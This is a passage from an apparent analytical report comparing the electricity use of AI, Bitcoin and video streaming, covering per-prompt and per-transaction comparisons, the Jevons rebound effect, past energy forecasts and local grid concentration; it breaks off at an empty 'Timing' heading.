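The forecast was about right, but these figures are too uncertain to show whether AI used slightly more or slightly less power than Bitcoin. De Vries-Gao considers loads of 55% to 75% and PUEs of 1.1 to 1.3 plausible, which would put his 23 GW estimate anywhere between 18 and 29 GW. Bitcoin's power use had also risen since he made the comparison in the spring. His December paper repeats the 23 GW estimate without new data, so it does not confirm the forecast.

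Bitcoin probably used more electricity than AI over 2025, because AI's power demand was much lower at the start of the year. If AI's demand rose steadily from 9.4 GW to 23 GW, de Vries-Gao's figures for the start and end of the year, it averaged 16.2 GW, or 142 TWh over the year. The IEA's figure for AI is 155 TWh, and the estimate for Bitcoin is 173 TWh. The ranges overlap, so the order is not certain.

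It is much clearer for 2026 that AI uses more electricity than Bitcoin. At the rate AI had reached by the start of the year, according to the IEA's figures, it would use about 189 TWh in 2026 even without further growth. The IEA expects electricity use in AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, which at a constant annual growth rate means 193 TWh in 2026. Another year of 50% growth would mean 233 TWh. Bitcoin's use was below its December 2025 rate for much of the year and probably totals 150 to 180 TWh.

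By mid-2026, Epoch AI put AI's power use at "tens of gigawatts", comparable to New York state's peak demand. Bitcoin's hashrate was then near its low for the year, and miners were drawing at most about 18 GW. Smid called the decline structural in *The 2026 Hashrate Contraction*, arguing that AI was outbidding miners for power and sites. That may be too strong, since the hashrate had recovered most of the loss by late October, but AI's lead in power use doesn't depend on the decline being structural.

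AI very probably uses more electricity than Bitcoin now. Only the narrow definition would put AI below Bitcoin in 2026, at 140 TWh after another year of 50% growth. That estimate is based on an old figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's newer figures suggest it is too low.

Journalists comparing AI with Bitcoin often reach a reasonable conclusion from an old number. In September, van Rooyen (2026) wrote in *Remember when bitcoin was killing the planet?* that Bitcoin used about 138 TWh and that this figure had barely changed in years, and concluded that AI had caught up. The 138 TWh estimate is for June 2024, but by the time the article appeared, AI had probably passed even Cambridge's later Bitcoin estimate of 190 TWh.

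### Overlapping totals

Adding the figures for the three technologies would count some electricity twice. Streaming companies keep their servers in data centres, so the 7 to 19 TWh those servers use is already part of the IEA's 485 TWh for all data centres.

Streaming also overlaps with AI, because the recommendation systems that choose the next video on YouTube or TikTok are AI models. Their electricity use counts toward both. Ritchie suspects that uses of this kind across the internet account for much of AI's electricity. No company publishes how much goes into recommending videos, but if it were a tenth of AI's 155 TWh, that would be 15.5 TWh, about as much as servers use to store and deliver the videos.

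Cryptocurrency causes the biggest overlap because some estimates of data centres' electricity use include mining. The Energy Institute's annual statistical review of world energy first included data centres in 2026, using S&P Global's figure of 788 TWh for 2025. Unlike the IEA's 485 TWh, that figure includes mining. Subtracting the 150 to 200 TWh that Our World in Data attributes to mining leaves 588 to 638 TWh, still 21% to 32% above the IEA's figure.

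The gap between the two series grew from 141 TWh in 2020, when they stood at 411 and 270 TWh, to 303 TWh in 2025. Bitcoin's use rose from 89 TWh in 2021 to about 173 TWh in 2025, which accounts for roughly half of that growth. The rest must come from other cryptocurrencies or from differences in how the two organisations estimate data centre electricity use.

AI's share depends on which total is used. Its 155 TWh is 32% of the IEA's figure and 20% of S&P's. S&P's total already includes about 173 TWh for Bitcoin, so adding Bitcoin to it counts that electricity twice.

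Some articles about AI still cite an older estimate that combines AI's electricity use with that of other computing. tech360.tv's *AI Carbon Footprint* (2025) repeats an IEA estimate that data centres, including AI and cryptocurrency, used 460 TWh in 2022 and would pass 1,000 TWh by 2026. iPhone Life's *Surprising AI Environmental Impact vs Regular Tech Use* gives the same forecast for "these same three systems". Both describe the total accurately, but readers of an article about AI can easily mistake it for AI's use alone.

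The 2022 figure of 460 TWh also isn't comparable with the IEA's current series, which leaves out cryptocurrency. On the IEA's current definition, data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025 alone, whereas comparing 460 TWh in 2022 with 485 TWh in 2025 would suggest growth of only 5% in three years. De Vries-Gao's December paper also uses 460 TWh, but for the electricity that power stations generated for data centres in 2024, without cryptocurrency. The data centres themselves used 415 TWh that year, and losses on the way probably account for the difference.

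The Simon Fraser University post that quoted the Cambridge index contains a larger error. It says that training AI models used 1,700 TWh between 2020 and 2024, or 425 TWh a year, and that this was 0.1% of the electricity used by data centres. But all data centres together used only 415 TWh in 2024, for every purpose. The IEA's estimates for data centres rise from 270 TWh in 2020 to 415 TWh in 2024 and total about 1,700 TWh over the five years, so the post almost certainly mistook the total for all data centres for the figure for training. If training accounted for 0.1% of that total, it used 1.7 TWh, or about 0.3 TWh a year. The post concluded in July 2025 that AI used more electricity than cryptocurrency, but its figures would not have supported that without the error.

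### An hour of streaming in AI requests

Defenders of AI often compare a chatbot question with an hour of video. Kamiya estimates that an hour of Netflix uses 77 Wh, and Google estimates that a median Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 Wh, so the hour uses about as much energy as 320 prompts.

The comparison includes a television's energy use for streaming but no screen for the prompt. The viewing device accounts for 55 of Kamiya's 77 Wh, while Google's figure covers only the data centre. The table repeats the calculation, leaving out more of the streaming chain in each column, and only the last column compares the same equipment.

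| AI request | Requests per hour of streaming, with screen (77 Wh) | Without screen (22 Wh) | Data centres only (4 Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt, 0.24 Wh | 320 | 92 | 17 |
| Input of 7,500 words, 2.5 Wh | 31 | 9 | 1.6 |
| Agent request with reasoning, 50–100 Wh | 0.8–1.5 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Generated video clip, about 100 Wh | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The comparison can also count the energy used by the device on which the prompt is written and read. A minute on a 30-watt laptop raises the prompt's total from 0.24 to 0.74 Wh, and the hour of streaming then equals about 104 prompts. On a phone drawing 2.5 watts, it equals about 275. Streaming still uses far more energy than a short question, but the ratio depends as much on the user's device as on the AI.

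People don't usually send 320 prompts in an hour. Someone who sends 30 uses about 7 Wh in the data centre, nearly twice what an hour of Netflix uses there. With the laptop running throughout, the total comes to about 37 Wh, roughly half of Kamiya's figure for streaming. The household's share of the electricity is also lower than for an hour of Netflix.

The comparison reverses for agents and generated video. An hour of streaming uses about as much energy as one or two agent requests with reasoning, based on the IEA's figure of 50 Wh per request, which counts only the GPUs. If the full amount is nearer 100 Wh, an hour of streaming uses less energy than one request. A generated clip uses about 67 Wh, roughly the same as an hour of streaming. That figure leaves out the clip's share of training, as does Google's figure for text.

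An average American household uses about 29,000 Wh of energy a day, according to Epoch AI, and would have to send more than 400 chatbot messages a day to add 1%. Four hours of streaming or three to six agent requests with reasoning would add about as much. The comparison with streaming is fair and reassuring for someone wondering whether to feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question, but it isn't reassuring for a programmer who keeps several agents running all day.

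### Electricity per Bitcoin transaction

Critics of Bitcoin often divide its electricity by the number of transactions. The network adds about 52,560 blocks a year. If each holds 3,000 transactions, an illustrative round number, the sum for 2025 is

173 TWh ÷ (52,560 × 3,000) = about 1,100 kWh per transaction.

That would power 14,000 hours of streaming, 4.6 million text prompts, or the average American household for more than five weeks.

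Dividing Bitcoin's electricity use by its number of transactions gives a correct average, but that average is almost no guide to how much electricity one more payment uses, because miners use the same amount on a full block as on an empty one. If the number of transactions halved, the average would double to 2,200 kWh even though miners used no more electricity than before.

The number of transactions is also a poor measure of how much people use Bitcoin. An exchange can pay hundreds of customers in a single transaction. It can also record trades between its customers in its private records, without adding anything to Bitcoin's ledger.

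Allocating the energy by revenue makes more sense, because revenue limits mining. If users' fees had added 0.61% to the block subsidy in 2025, as they did in late November 2026, the fee on an average transaction would have paid for about 7 kWh, with the subsidy covering the rest. That is still equivalent to about 90 hours of streaming, so a Bitcoin payment looks energy-intensive even when only the fee's share is counted.

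The subsidy is worth more when the price of bitcoin rises, so people who buy and hold the currency encourage more mining than people who spend it. A per-transaction figure assigns none of the electricity to someone who bought bitcoins years ago and never moved them, so Bitcoin's annual total is the better basis for comparison.

### The claim that Netflix pollutes 500 times more than ChatGPT

In December 2025, tech360.tv, citing Forbes, reported that an hour of Netflix can produce 500 times as much carbon dioxide as two text prompts to Gemini or ChatGPT. iPhone Life repeated the claim. The figure comes from TRG Datacenters, which sells data-centre services and so has a commercial interest in making AI's electricity use look small.

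TRG's ranking lists 42 grams of CO2 for an hour of high-definition streaming, 17.5 for a short AI-generated video, 17 for an hour on Zoom, 4.7 for a short email, 1 for an AI-generated image and 0.105 for a chatbot prompt. The figure of 500 comes from dividing the 42 grams for streaming by 0.084 grams, the total for two Gemini prompts.

The ranking puts streaming at 0.12 kWh an hour, so TRG must have assumed a carbon intensity of 350 grams per kWh. At that intensity, 0.084 grams corresponds to 0.24 Wh, which is Google's figure for one prompt, but TRG seems to have used it for two. Correcting this halves the ratio to 250. With the ranking's own figure for a chatbot prompt, two prompts emit 0.21 grams, which makes the ratio 200.

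TRG's 120 Wh for streaming matches the low end of Kamiya's first estimate, which he later lowered. TRG's figure also includes the screen, which the figure for prompts leaves out. The next table shows the corrections one at a time.

| Comparison with two Gemini prompts | Streaming | Two prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 120 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 500 |
| With Google's figure for each prompt | 120 Wh | 0.48 Wh | 250 |
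| With Kamiya's later figure for streaming | 77 Wh | 0.48 Wh | 160 |
| Without the viewer's screen | 22 Wh | 0.48 Wh | 46 |
| Data centres only | 4 Wh | 0.48 Wh | 8 |

Comparing emissions instead of electricity can raise the ratio again. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reports Google's figure of 0.03 grams per prompt, or only 125 grams per kWh, which reflects the company's clean energy. Using that figure for the prompts and 42 grams for streaming would give a ratio of 700, but this would compare Google's clean electricity with a more ordinary mix for the television.

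Figures that TRG published earlier in 2025, reported by FOSS Force (2025), also undermine the ranking. They put a Gemini query at 1.6 grams and an email without an attachment at about 0.3. According to TRG, then, a Gemini query emitted about five times as much as an email in the spring but less than a fiftieth as much in December. Google's new measurements could explain the lower figure for Gemini, but no obvious change in email explains why its figure rose 16-fold.

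An hour of streaming does use much more electricity than two short chatbot questions, as claimed. That does not support the broader headline that Netflix pollutes more than ChatGPT, because that comparison requires totals for both services. The ranking leaves out training, as tech360.tv points out. By its own figures, generating three AI videos causes more emissions than streaming an hour of Netflix.

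### Comparing digital tasks with what they replace

An hour of streaming can't replace 320 chatbot questions, so comparing their energy use does little to show whether either is wasteful. The British government instead commissioned the consultancy Europe Economics to compare digital services with the activities they replace. The first study was *Impact of Growth of Data Centres on Energy Consumption* (2025), and a 2026 follow-up with the same title added ten more comparisons.

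The studies define one task, such as watching a film or translating a document, and add up the British electricity needed to do it each way. They count data centres, networks, users' devices and, for office work, the worker's share of the building. The table gives the central estimates for some comparisons.

| Digital task | Alternative | Digital | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming (2025) | Blu-ray disc made in the UK | 1.05 kWh | 1.13 kWh |
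| E-book (2025) | Book printed in the UK | 0.003 kWh | 5.16 kWh |
| AI translation (2025) | Human translator | 0.006 kWh | 62.79 kWh |
| Streaming (2026) | Broadcast television | 0.77 kWh | 0.41 kWh |
| AI-assisted coding (2026) | Coding without AI | 18.84 kWh | 31.39 kWh |
| AI-assisted email drafting (2026) | Drafting without AI | 7.54 kWh | 12.56 kWh |
| AI-assisted copy-editing (2026) | Copy-editing without AI | 3.09 kWh | 3.62 kWh |

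Whether streaming uses more electricity depends on what it replaces. It uses about as much as a British-made Blu-ray disc. It uses more than a disc made abroad (0.66 kWh), but only because the study's figures exclude electricity used in other countries. Streaming also uses nearly twice as much as broadcast television. Europe Economics estimates that moving every remaining viewer of British terrestrial broadcasts to streaming could add 1.8 TWh a year, or about 0.6% of the country's electricity demand.

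Data transmission causes most of that difference. In the 2025 study, Europe Economics calculated transmission energy from a fixed amount of electricity per gigabyte. If the follow-up does the same, 1.8 TWh is probably too high for the immediate effect, because home routers and fixed networks draw nearly the same power however much data they carry. Broadcasting's electricity use would also fall only once operators switched off transmitters, which use the same amount regardless of how many people watch.

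In the 2025 study, a human translator uses about 10,000 times as much electricity as the AI, but almost all of it goes to lighting, heating, cooling and equipment for the office. If the translator stays in the same office and does other work after the AI takes over the task, the building uses as much electricity as before, and the AI's use adds to that total.

The follow-up is more realistic because it keeps the worker and gives them an AI assistant. The energy savings shrink from more than 99.9% to between 15% for copy-editing and 59% for transcription and demand forecasting. AI-assisted coding and email drafting both use exactly 60% as much energy as the manual versions, which suggests the result mostly reflects an assumption that AI saves 40% of the worker's time. If so, the AI itself accounts for no more than about 0.01 kWh of the 18.84 kWh for coding.

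That is a very small allowance for a coding agent. The task that Luo and colleagues measured used 0.83 kWh when it ran alone on a server, though it would use less in a busy commercial service. A programmer would still need to run about 15 such tasks to cancel the 12.55 kWh saving reported in the study. Ordinary use of agents could therefore leave some of that saving, but only if the office actually used less electricity when the work finished early.

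Europe Economics holds the amount of work constant to separate the direct effect of a digital service from the effect of economic growth. The studies therefore show that AI can reduce the electricity needed for a given task, but they cannot show that it reduces a country's electricity use, because workers who finish sooner usually take on more work.

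## What drives growth in each, and how past forecasts fared

A technology's total electricity use is the product of two numbers:

total electricity = number of uses × energy per use

If the number of uses doubles while the energy per use halves, the total stays the same. The table applies the formula to each technology. It uses internet traffic as a stand-in for streaming because most of that traffic is video.

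| Technology | Period | Number of uses | Energy per use | Total electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data networks, per gigabyte | 2015–2022 | about 7 times as many | down about 80% | up 18–64% |
| Bitcoin, per guess | June 2024–December 2025 | 1.9 times as many | down 28% | up 38% |
| AI-focused data centres, per task | 2025 | unknown | down at least 90% for the same task | up 50% |

Streaming grew while the equipment behind it became much more efficient. Internet traffic rose about sevenfold between 2015 and 2022, according to the IEA, but network electricity use rose from 220 TWh to only 260–360 TWh, and data centre use, excluding cryptocurrency, from 200 TWh to 240–340 TWh, according to Rottenberg and colleagues. Many viewers watched streams on televisions they would otherwise have used for broadcasts, so much of the screens' electricity use was not new. There is also a limit to how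 many hours a day people can watch.

The formula describes Bitcoin's growth but doesn't explain it. Miners made nearly twice as many guesses in December 2025 as in June 2024 because mining revenue could cover the cost, and revenue limits their total energy use no matter how efficient the machines become.

AI has neither limit. Software agents can work without anyone watching, and no software formula sets what AI companies earn. Van Rooyen concludes that nothing caps AI's electricity use. That is true of the technology itself, but AI companies still need customers, investors, chips and grid connections.

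### What limits AI's growth

Electricity use by data centres rose 17% in 2025, and use by AI-focused data centres rose 50%, according to the IEA. Data centres accounted for about 70 TWh of the rise of around 800 TWh in world electricity demand.

Electricity prices do little to restrain this growth. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's main report on the subject, puts the cost of building and equipping an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Over an assumed five-year lifetime, the midpoint of $45,000 works out to $9,000 a year. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives an American industrial electricity price of 7 to 8 cents per kWh. At that price, running one kilowatt all year costs about $660. Electricity therefore makes up about 7% of the combined annual cost, compared with 46% in Buterin's cost table for Bitcoin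 mining.

Money for construction matters far more. Capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026. Spencer and Singh calculate that their central projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can pay from their own funds. If investors lost confidence, construction would slow, but existing data centres would probably keep running because their owners have already paid for the chips, which cost much more than electricity.

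Physical shortages also slow construction. Spencer and Singh report these delays:

| Item | Delay |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| New memory-chip factory | about 2 years |

Memory is the tightest constraint on AI servers. Its price rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and inventories fell from nearly four months' supply to about three weeks'. Analysts cited in the report estimate that memory makers can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 American projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, in the second quarter of 2025 alone.

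### The IEA's projections for 2030

In its central scenario, the IEA projects that all data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, nearly twice the 485 TWh of 2025 and around 3% of world electricity demand. AI-focused data centres would triple their use, to about 465 TWh.

Starting from server shipments, the IEA's model estimates the average power of each type of server as

average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

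where utilisation is the share of the server's computing capacity in use. It then adds storage and network equipment inside the data centre and multiplies by the PUE.

Three other scenarios change the assumptions of the central "Base" case. "Lift-Off" assumes faster adoption of AI and fewer bottlenecks, while "Headwinds" assumes slower adoption, less investment and more delays. "High Efficiency" keeps demand for AI the same as in "Base" but assumes more efficient models and equipment.

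| Scenario | Electricity in 2030 | Electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

The IEA has barely changed its Base figure since its 2025 report, but it has cut its highest scenario, Lift-Off. In the 2025 version, data centres tripled their 2024 energy use by 2030, which implies about 1,250 TWh. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by a reviewer of the 2025 report, calls this cut the only significant revision and attributes it to physical limits on construction.

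The range for 2030 is only about 10% either side of the middle, which probably understates the uncertainty. All four scenarios rely on the same kind of shipment data, and a large error in the utilisation rate would affect them all. The Base case also assumes that electricity use by AI-focused data centres triples in five years, or grows by about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. If it kept growing by 50% a year, it would reach about 1,180 TWh in 2030, more than the Lift-Off total for all data centres worldwide.

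### Jevons and the rebound effect

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using fuel more efficiently increases total consumption. James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for the same work, so steam power became affordable in industries that had never used it, and Britain's coal use rose sharply.

When the rebound effect is larger than the original saving, so that total use rises, economists speak of the Jevons paradox.

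If an AI company handles 1 billion tasks a day at 1 Wh each, then cuts the energy per task tenfold, its total energy use will depend on how many more tasks people request because of the lower cost.

| Tasks a day | Energy per task | Daily electricity | Share of the saving cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (before) | 1 Wh | 1 GWh | – |
| 1 billion | 0.1 Wh | 0.1 GWh | 0% |
| 5 billion | 0.1 Wh | 0.5 GWh | 44% |
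| 10 billion | 0.1 Wh | 1 GWh | 100% |
| 15 billion | 0.1 Wh | 1.5 GWh | 156% |

The last row resembles what happened in 2025. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If all their work had become ten times as efficient, they would have done about 15 times as much of it.

Part of that increase came from heavier tasks. The main AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times as much revenue, while many people moved from simple questions to reasoning models and agents. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) also found a shift to better models in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but because of this shift, customers still paid roughly the same average price per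 token.

### Whether cheaper AI caused the extra use

AI's efficiency and total electricity use both rose, but that does not prove that one caused the other. Models also became more capable, companies promoted them heavily, and investors paid for more data centres, which could have produced the same rise in electricity use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Dual Paradoxes* (2025) nonetheless treats the rise as confirmation of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use.

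Company accounts are only slightly better evidence. *Expert Assessment* (2025) cites Meta's 2022 finding that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses. But Meta's engineers couldn't tell how many of the projects that went ahead would have done so without the gains. Litowitz and colleagues similarly say that the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap model caused a surge in demand in January 2025, but they don't separate the effect of its price from the effect of the attention it received.

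A proper test needs the price elasticity of demand, or how strongly use responds to price. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) points out that a direct rebound requires elastic demand as well as greater efficiency. If prices fall by the same factor as energy per task, total energy use rises only when the elasticity is above one. The fifteenfold increase in the example implies an elasticity of about 1.18. If the elasticity were 0.5, a tenfold price cut would roughly triple the number of tasks, and total electricity use would fall by about two-thirds.

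Demirer and colleagues estimated this elasticity with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. Several companies often sell the same model at different prices, so the researchers could see how its use shifted as prices changed from day to day. They found elasticities just above one. But some customers who respond to a price cut are only switching from another seller, which doesn't increase total use. The elasticity for the whole market is therefore probably lower, and the researchers consider a short-run Jevons paradox unlikely.

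Their result covers only the short run and one part of the market. A company may need months to build a product around cheaper AI, and the product's AI use would not appear in day-to-day data. The researchers also acknowledge they could not fully rule out sellers changing prices in response to demand, which would distort the estimate.

Switching between models can easily be mistaken for new demand. For example, OpenAI heavily discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which had no discount. The price cut clearly increased use of the discounted models, but most of the market share they gained came from other companies' models, so the total increase must have been much smaller.

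OpenRouter later reported that use was even higher after the discounts ended, mostly because of a few very heavy users. Some of them may have built lasting products during the sale. Prices also stayed below their old level, because OpenAI had also cut its list prices by about 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The usage figures count tokens, which are an unreliable guide to electricity use because a customer who moves from a large model to a small one can use more tokens but less energy.

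*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that overall demand responded weakly to price, although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that their total consumption rose sharply. This fits other evidence that cheaper AI leads to some extra use, but it does not show that the extra use cancels the whole saving. Price also matters less where computing is a small part of the total cost. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) gives the example of companies that use AI to evaluate work, for which the cost of integrating and reviewing the results may matter more than the price of the AI.

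For now, shortages may matter more than elasticity. In mid-2026, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy, quoted by the investor Tunguz, said the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year, and probably not in 2027 either. When customers are waiting, a company that makes its models more efficient can use the freed chips to serve more of them, so its electricity use depends on how many chips it has. Efficiency could reduce electricity use only once companies had enough chips to leave some idle or cancel orders.

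### The 1999 claim about computers and coal

Sceptics of AI energy projections often point out that earlier warnings about computing's energy use were wrong. How reassuring that is depends on why those warnings were wrong.

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet would require much more coal. They estimated that it took about a pound of coal to create, store and move 2 megabytes of data (reprinted in Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). A pound of coal generates roughly 1 kWh, so their estimate implies about 500 kWh per gigabyte, a thousand times the figure the Shift Project later used for networks.

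Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity in 1998 and all digital equipment 13%. He predicted that the digital share would reach half within a decade. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, put the share for office, telecoms and network equipment at about 3%, including the electricity used to make it. Growth in American electricity sales had also slowed, from 2.6% a year in 1985–1995 to 2.1% after 1995, just as internet use took off.

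The largest errors concerned how much power the equipment drew. Mills assumed 1,000 watts for a computer and monitor, but measurements showed 150 to 200. He also treated spending as evidence of electricity use, arguing that Americans had bought more than $1 trillion of computer hardware in three years and that every piece plugged into a wall. Koomey replied that companies were spending more on mainframe computers than ten years earlier, even though each new one used less than half as much power.

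AI projections are less likely to repeat the first mistake. Manufacturers publish the power ratings of AI chips, researchers have measured whole servers, and the IEA's model uses the power that servers draw in operation instead of their higher rated maximum. Koomey was also one of the IEA report's reviewers. How heavily the servers are used remains uncertain, but an error as large as Mills's fivefold error for computers is unlikely.

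Forecasts still often make the second mistake by treating every proposed data centre as future demand. In Texas, requests for grid connections from large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The state's highest demand ever was 85 GW. Spencer and Singh warn that developers will build only a limited share of these projects, so adding up the requests would greatly overstate future electricity use.

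### Bitcoin forecasts from 2017 and 2018

In December 2017, Newsweek reported that Bitcoin was on track to consume all the world's energy by 2020. The forecast assumed that recent growth of about 25% a month would continue. At that rate, a network using 30 TWh a year would reach about 24,000 TWh, roughly the world's electricity use at the time, in 30 months. Cambridge's revised estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use in 2021 is 89 TWh. Bitcoin's price fell sharply in 2018, and miners could not keep expanding without the revenue to pay for it.

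The following October, Camilo Mora and colleagues argued in Nature Climate Change that Bitcoin alone could push global warming above 2°C within three decades. They assumed that Bitcoin would spread like earlier technologies such as credit cards, and that its emissions would rise with the number of payments. But Bitcoin's electricity use does not depend on the number of payments, and its ledger could not hold as many as that growth would require. People make more than 300 billion cashless payments a year worldwide, while Bitcoin can record only about 160 million a year at 3,000 per block.

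The starting point was also too high. Mora and colleagues estimated that Bitcoin emitted 69 million tonnes in 2017. Cambridge's figure for mid-2024, when the network was far larger, was about 40 million. Critics pointed out that the 2017 estimate included old mining machines that would have lost money.

Each extra AI request does require extra computing, as was assumed of each extra payment. But it would be a mistake to assume that the energy per request stays constant for years. The IEA avoids that assumption by counting servers instead of requests.

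If electricity use by AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year, it would reach about 8,900 TWh in 2035, more than a quarter of the world's electricity demand in 2025. The IEA's central figure for all data centres in 2035 is 1,193 TWh. Anyone forecasting continued 50% growth would need to explain who will pay for the data centres and where the chips and power will come from.

### Forecasts based on data traffic

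In a 2015 paper behind much of the Shift Project's estimate, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that communication technology would use about 21% of the world's electricity in 2030, and 51% in the worst case. In their middle scenario, data centres would use about 3,000 TWh, roughly three times what the IEA now projects with AI included.

Traffic did grow enormously, but the paper underestimated how quickly equipment would improve. It also tied electricity use too closely to data volume, which barely affects how much power routers and fixed networks use.

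Efficiency gains could also surprise people forecasting AI's energy use. Spencer and Singh report that leading AI chips have been doing 30% to 40% more work per watt each year, and that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months. But companies cannot repeat some of the earlier savings. Many have already moved their computing from small, inefficient server rooms to very large data centres. The average PUE of these large centres was already 1.13 in 2025, so even eliminating all their cooling and other overhead would save only about 12% of their electricity.

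AI chips, unlike routers, draw more power when they are busier. Falling energy per task therefore reduces total energy use only if companies buy fewer chips or use them less, and they are currently doing the opposite.

### Forecasts of AI's electricity use so far

Forecasts of AI's energy use have already been both too high and too low. In January 2024, the IEA projected that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency together would use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central figure of about 800. Many articles quoted only the top of the range. If data centres' electricity use grows by 14% to 17% in 2026, it will reach about 555 to 565 TWh. Adding 150 to 180 TWh for Bitcoin gives 705 to 745 TWh, somewhat below the IEA's central figure and far below the top of its range.

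De Vries, by contrast, estimated in 2023 that AI servers could use 85 to 134 TWh a year by 2027. AI-focused data centres already used 155 TWh in 2025. Under the narrower definition, AI used about 93 TWh, which was still within his range. He assumed that Nvidia would make 1.5 million AI servers in 2027, counted only the servers made that year, and left out cooling. The same paper included his outdated estimate of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, so an analyst can overestimate the energy of a single query and still underestimate AI's total.

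Other low forecasts came from analysts who expected slow growth to continue. In 2016, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, barely more than in 2014. It later estimated that they used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Efficiency gains had kept electricity use nearly flat for years, but then demand grew faster. For Bitcoin, de Vries suggested in 2018 that the network might eventually draw 7.67 GW, or 67 TWh a year, a level it had passed by 2021.

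Whether a forecast looks right can also depend on when someone checks it. Litowitz and colleagues recall a 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich on whether five metals would become more expensive. Simon won in 1990, when all five were cheaper after adjusting for inflation. If the bet had run until 2011, he would have lost on four of them. The 1999 forecast was badly wrong for its own decade, but someone who concluded from its failure in 2015 that computing would never put much pressure on electricity supplies would also have been wrong.

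The alarming forecasts that failed are good reasons to reject forecasts that extend one year's growth indefinitely or assume every proposed data centre will be built. They are weak evidence against the IEA's projection for 2030, which already assumes much slower growth and large efficiency gains. Growth in 2025, the first check on that projection, matched it. The IEA is far less certain about the years after 2030, and its highest scenario for 2035 is 74% above its lowest.

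## Effects on local grids, electricity prices and emissions

Two technologies that use the same amount of electricity in a year can affect a power grid very differently. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so power companies build enough plants and lines for the hours of highest demand. Much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the time. A new load's effect depends on where it connects, when it draws power, whether it can switch off and which power stations supply it.

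The table compares three invented users on the same grid.

| User | Pattern of use | Yearly electricity | Added to the evening peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 1 GW at all hours | 8.76 TWh | 1 GW |
| Televisions | 4 GW for six hours every evening | 8.76 TWh | 4 GW |
| Bitcoin mine | 1 GW, except in the 100 hours of highest demand | 8.66 TWh | 0 GW |

The televisions, the data centre and the mine use almost the same amount of electricity in a year, but the grid needs four extra gigawatts of supply for the televisions, one for the data centre and none for the mine.

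### Local concentration

Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but companies build them close together. Our World in Data puts their share at 1.6% in Europe and 5% in the United States, where five regional clusters hold nearly half of the country's data-centre capacity.

Ireland has some of the best figures because its statistics office, the CSO, works from meter readings.

| Year | Data centres | All other customers | Data centres' share |
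|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 TWh | 23.4 TWh | 5% |
| 2022 | 5.3 TWh | 24.6 TWh | 18% |
| 2025 | 7.7 TWh | 25.3 TWh | 23% |

Ireland's data centres now use more electricity than all its urban households, and they accounted for 77% of the growth in the country's metered use between 2015 and 2025. The recent AI boom cannot explain most of the increase in their use, because nearly two-thirds of it came by the end of 2022, when OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT. The figures cover every kind of data centre, including those that store and send video.

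Data centres use about a quarter of Virginia's electricity. Electricity sales to the state's businesses rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026). *Powering Intelligence*, an EPRI study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects that data centres' share of the state's electricity use will reach 39% to 57% by 2030. In the study's middle scenario, their share also exceeds 20% in seven other states.

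These projections depend on which planned projects go ahead. According to the American Public Power Association, the low scenario includes most sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high scenario includes all sites in both groups and 30% of those in early planning. EPRI's totals include cryptocurrency mining, so AI accounts for only part of them.

Bitcoin mines can be just as concentrated. Riot Platforms (2026), the American miner, describes a power portfolio of nearly 2 GW, most of it at two sites in Texas. By comparison, Ireland's data centres together drew an average of about 0.87 GW in 2025. But miners send and receive very little data, so they can set up wherever power is cheap, including far from cities.

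Streaming uses most of its electricity in viewers' homes and in the networks that serve them. This demand is distributed roughly as viewers are, so no single local grid has to supply a large part of it.

### Timing

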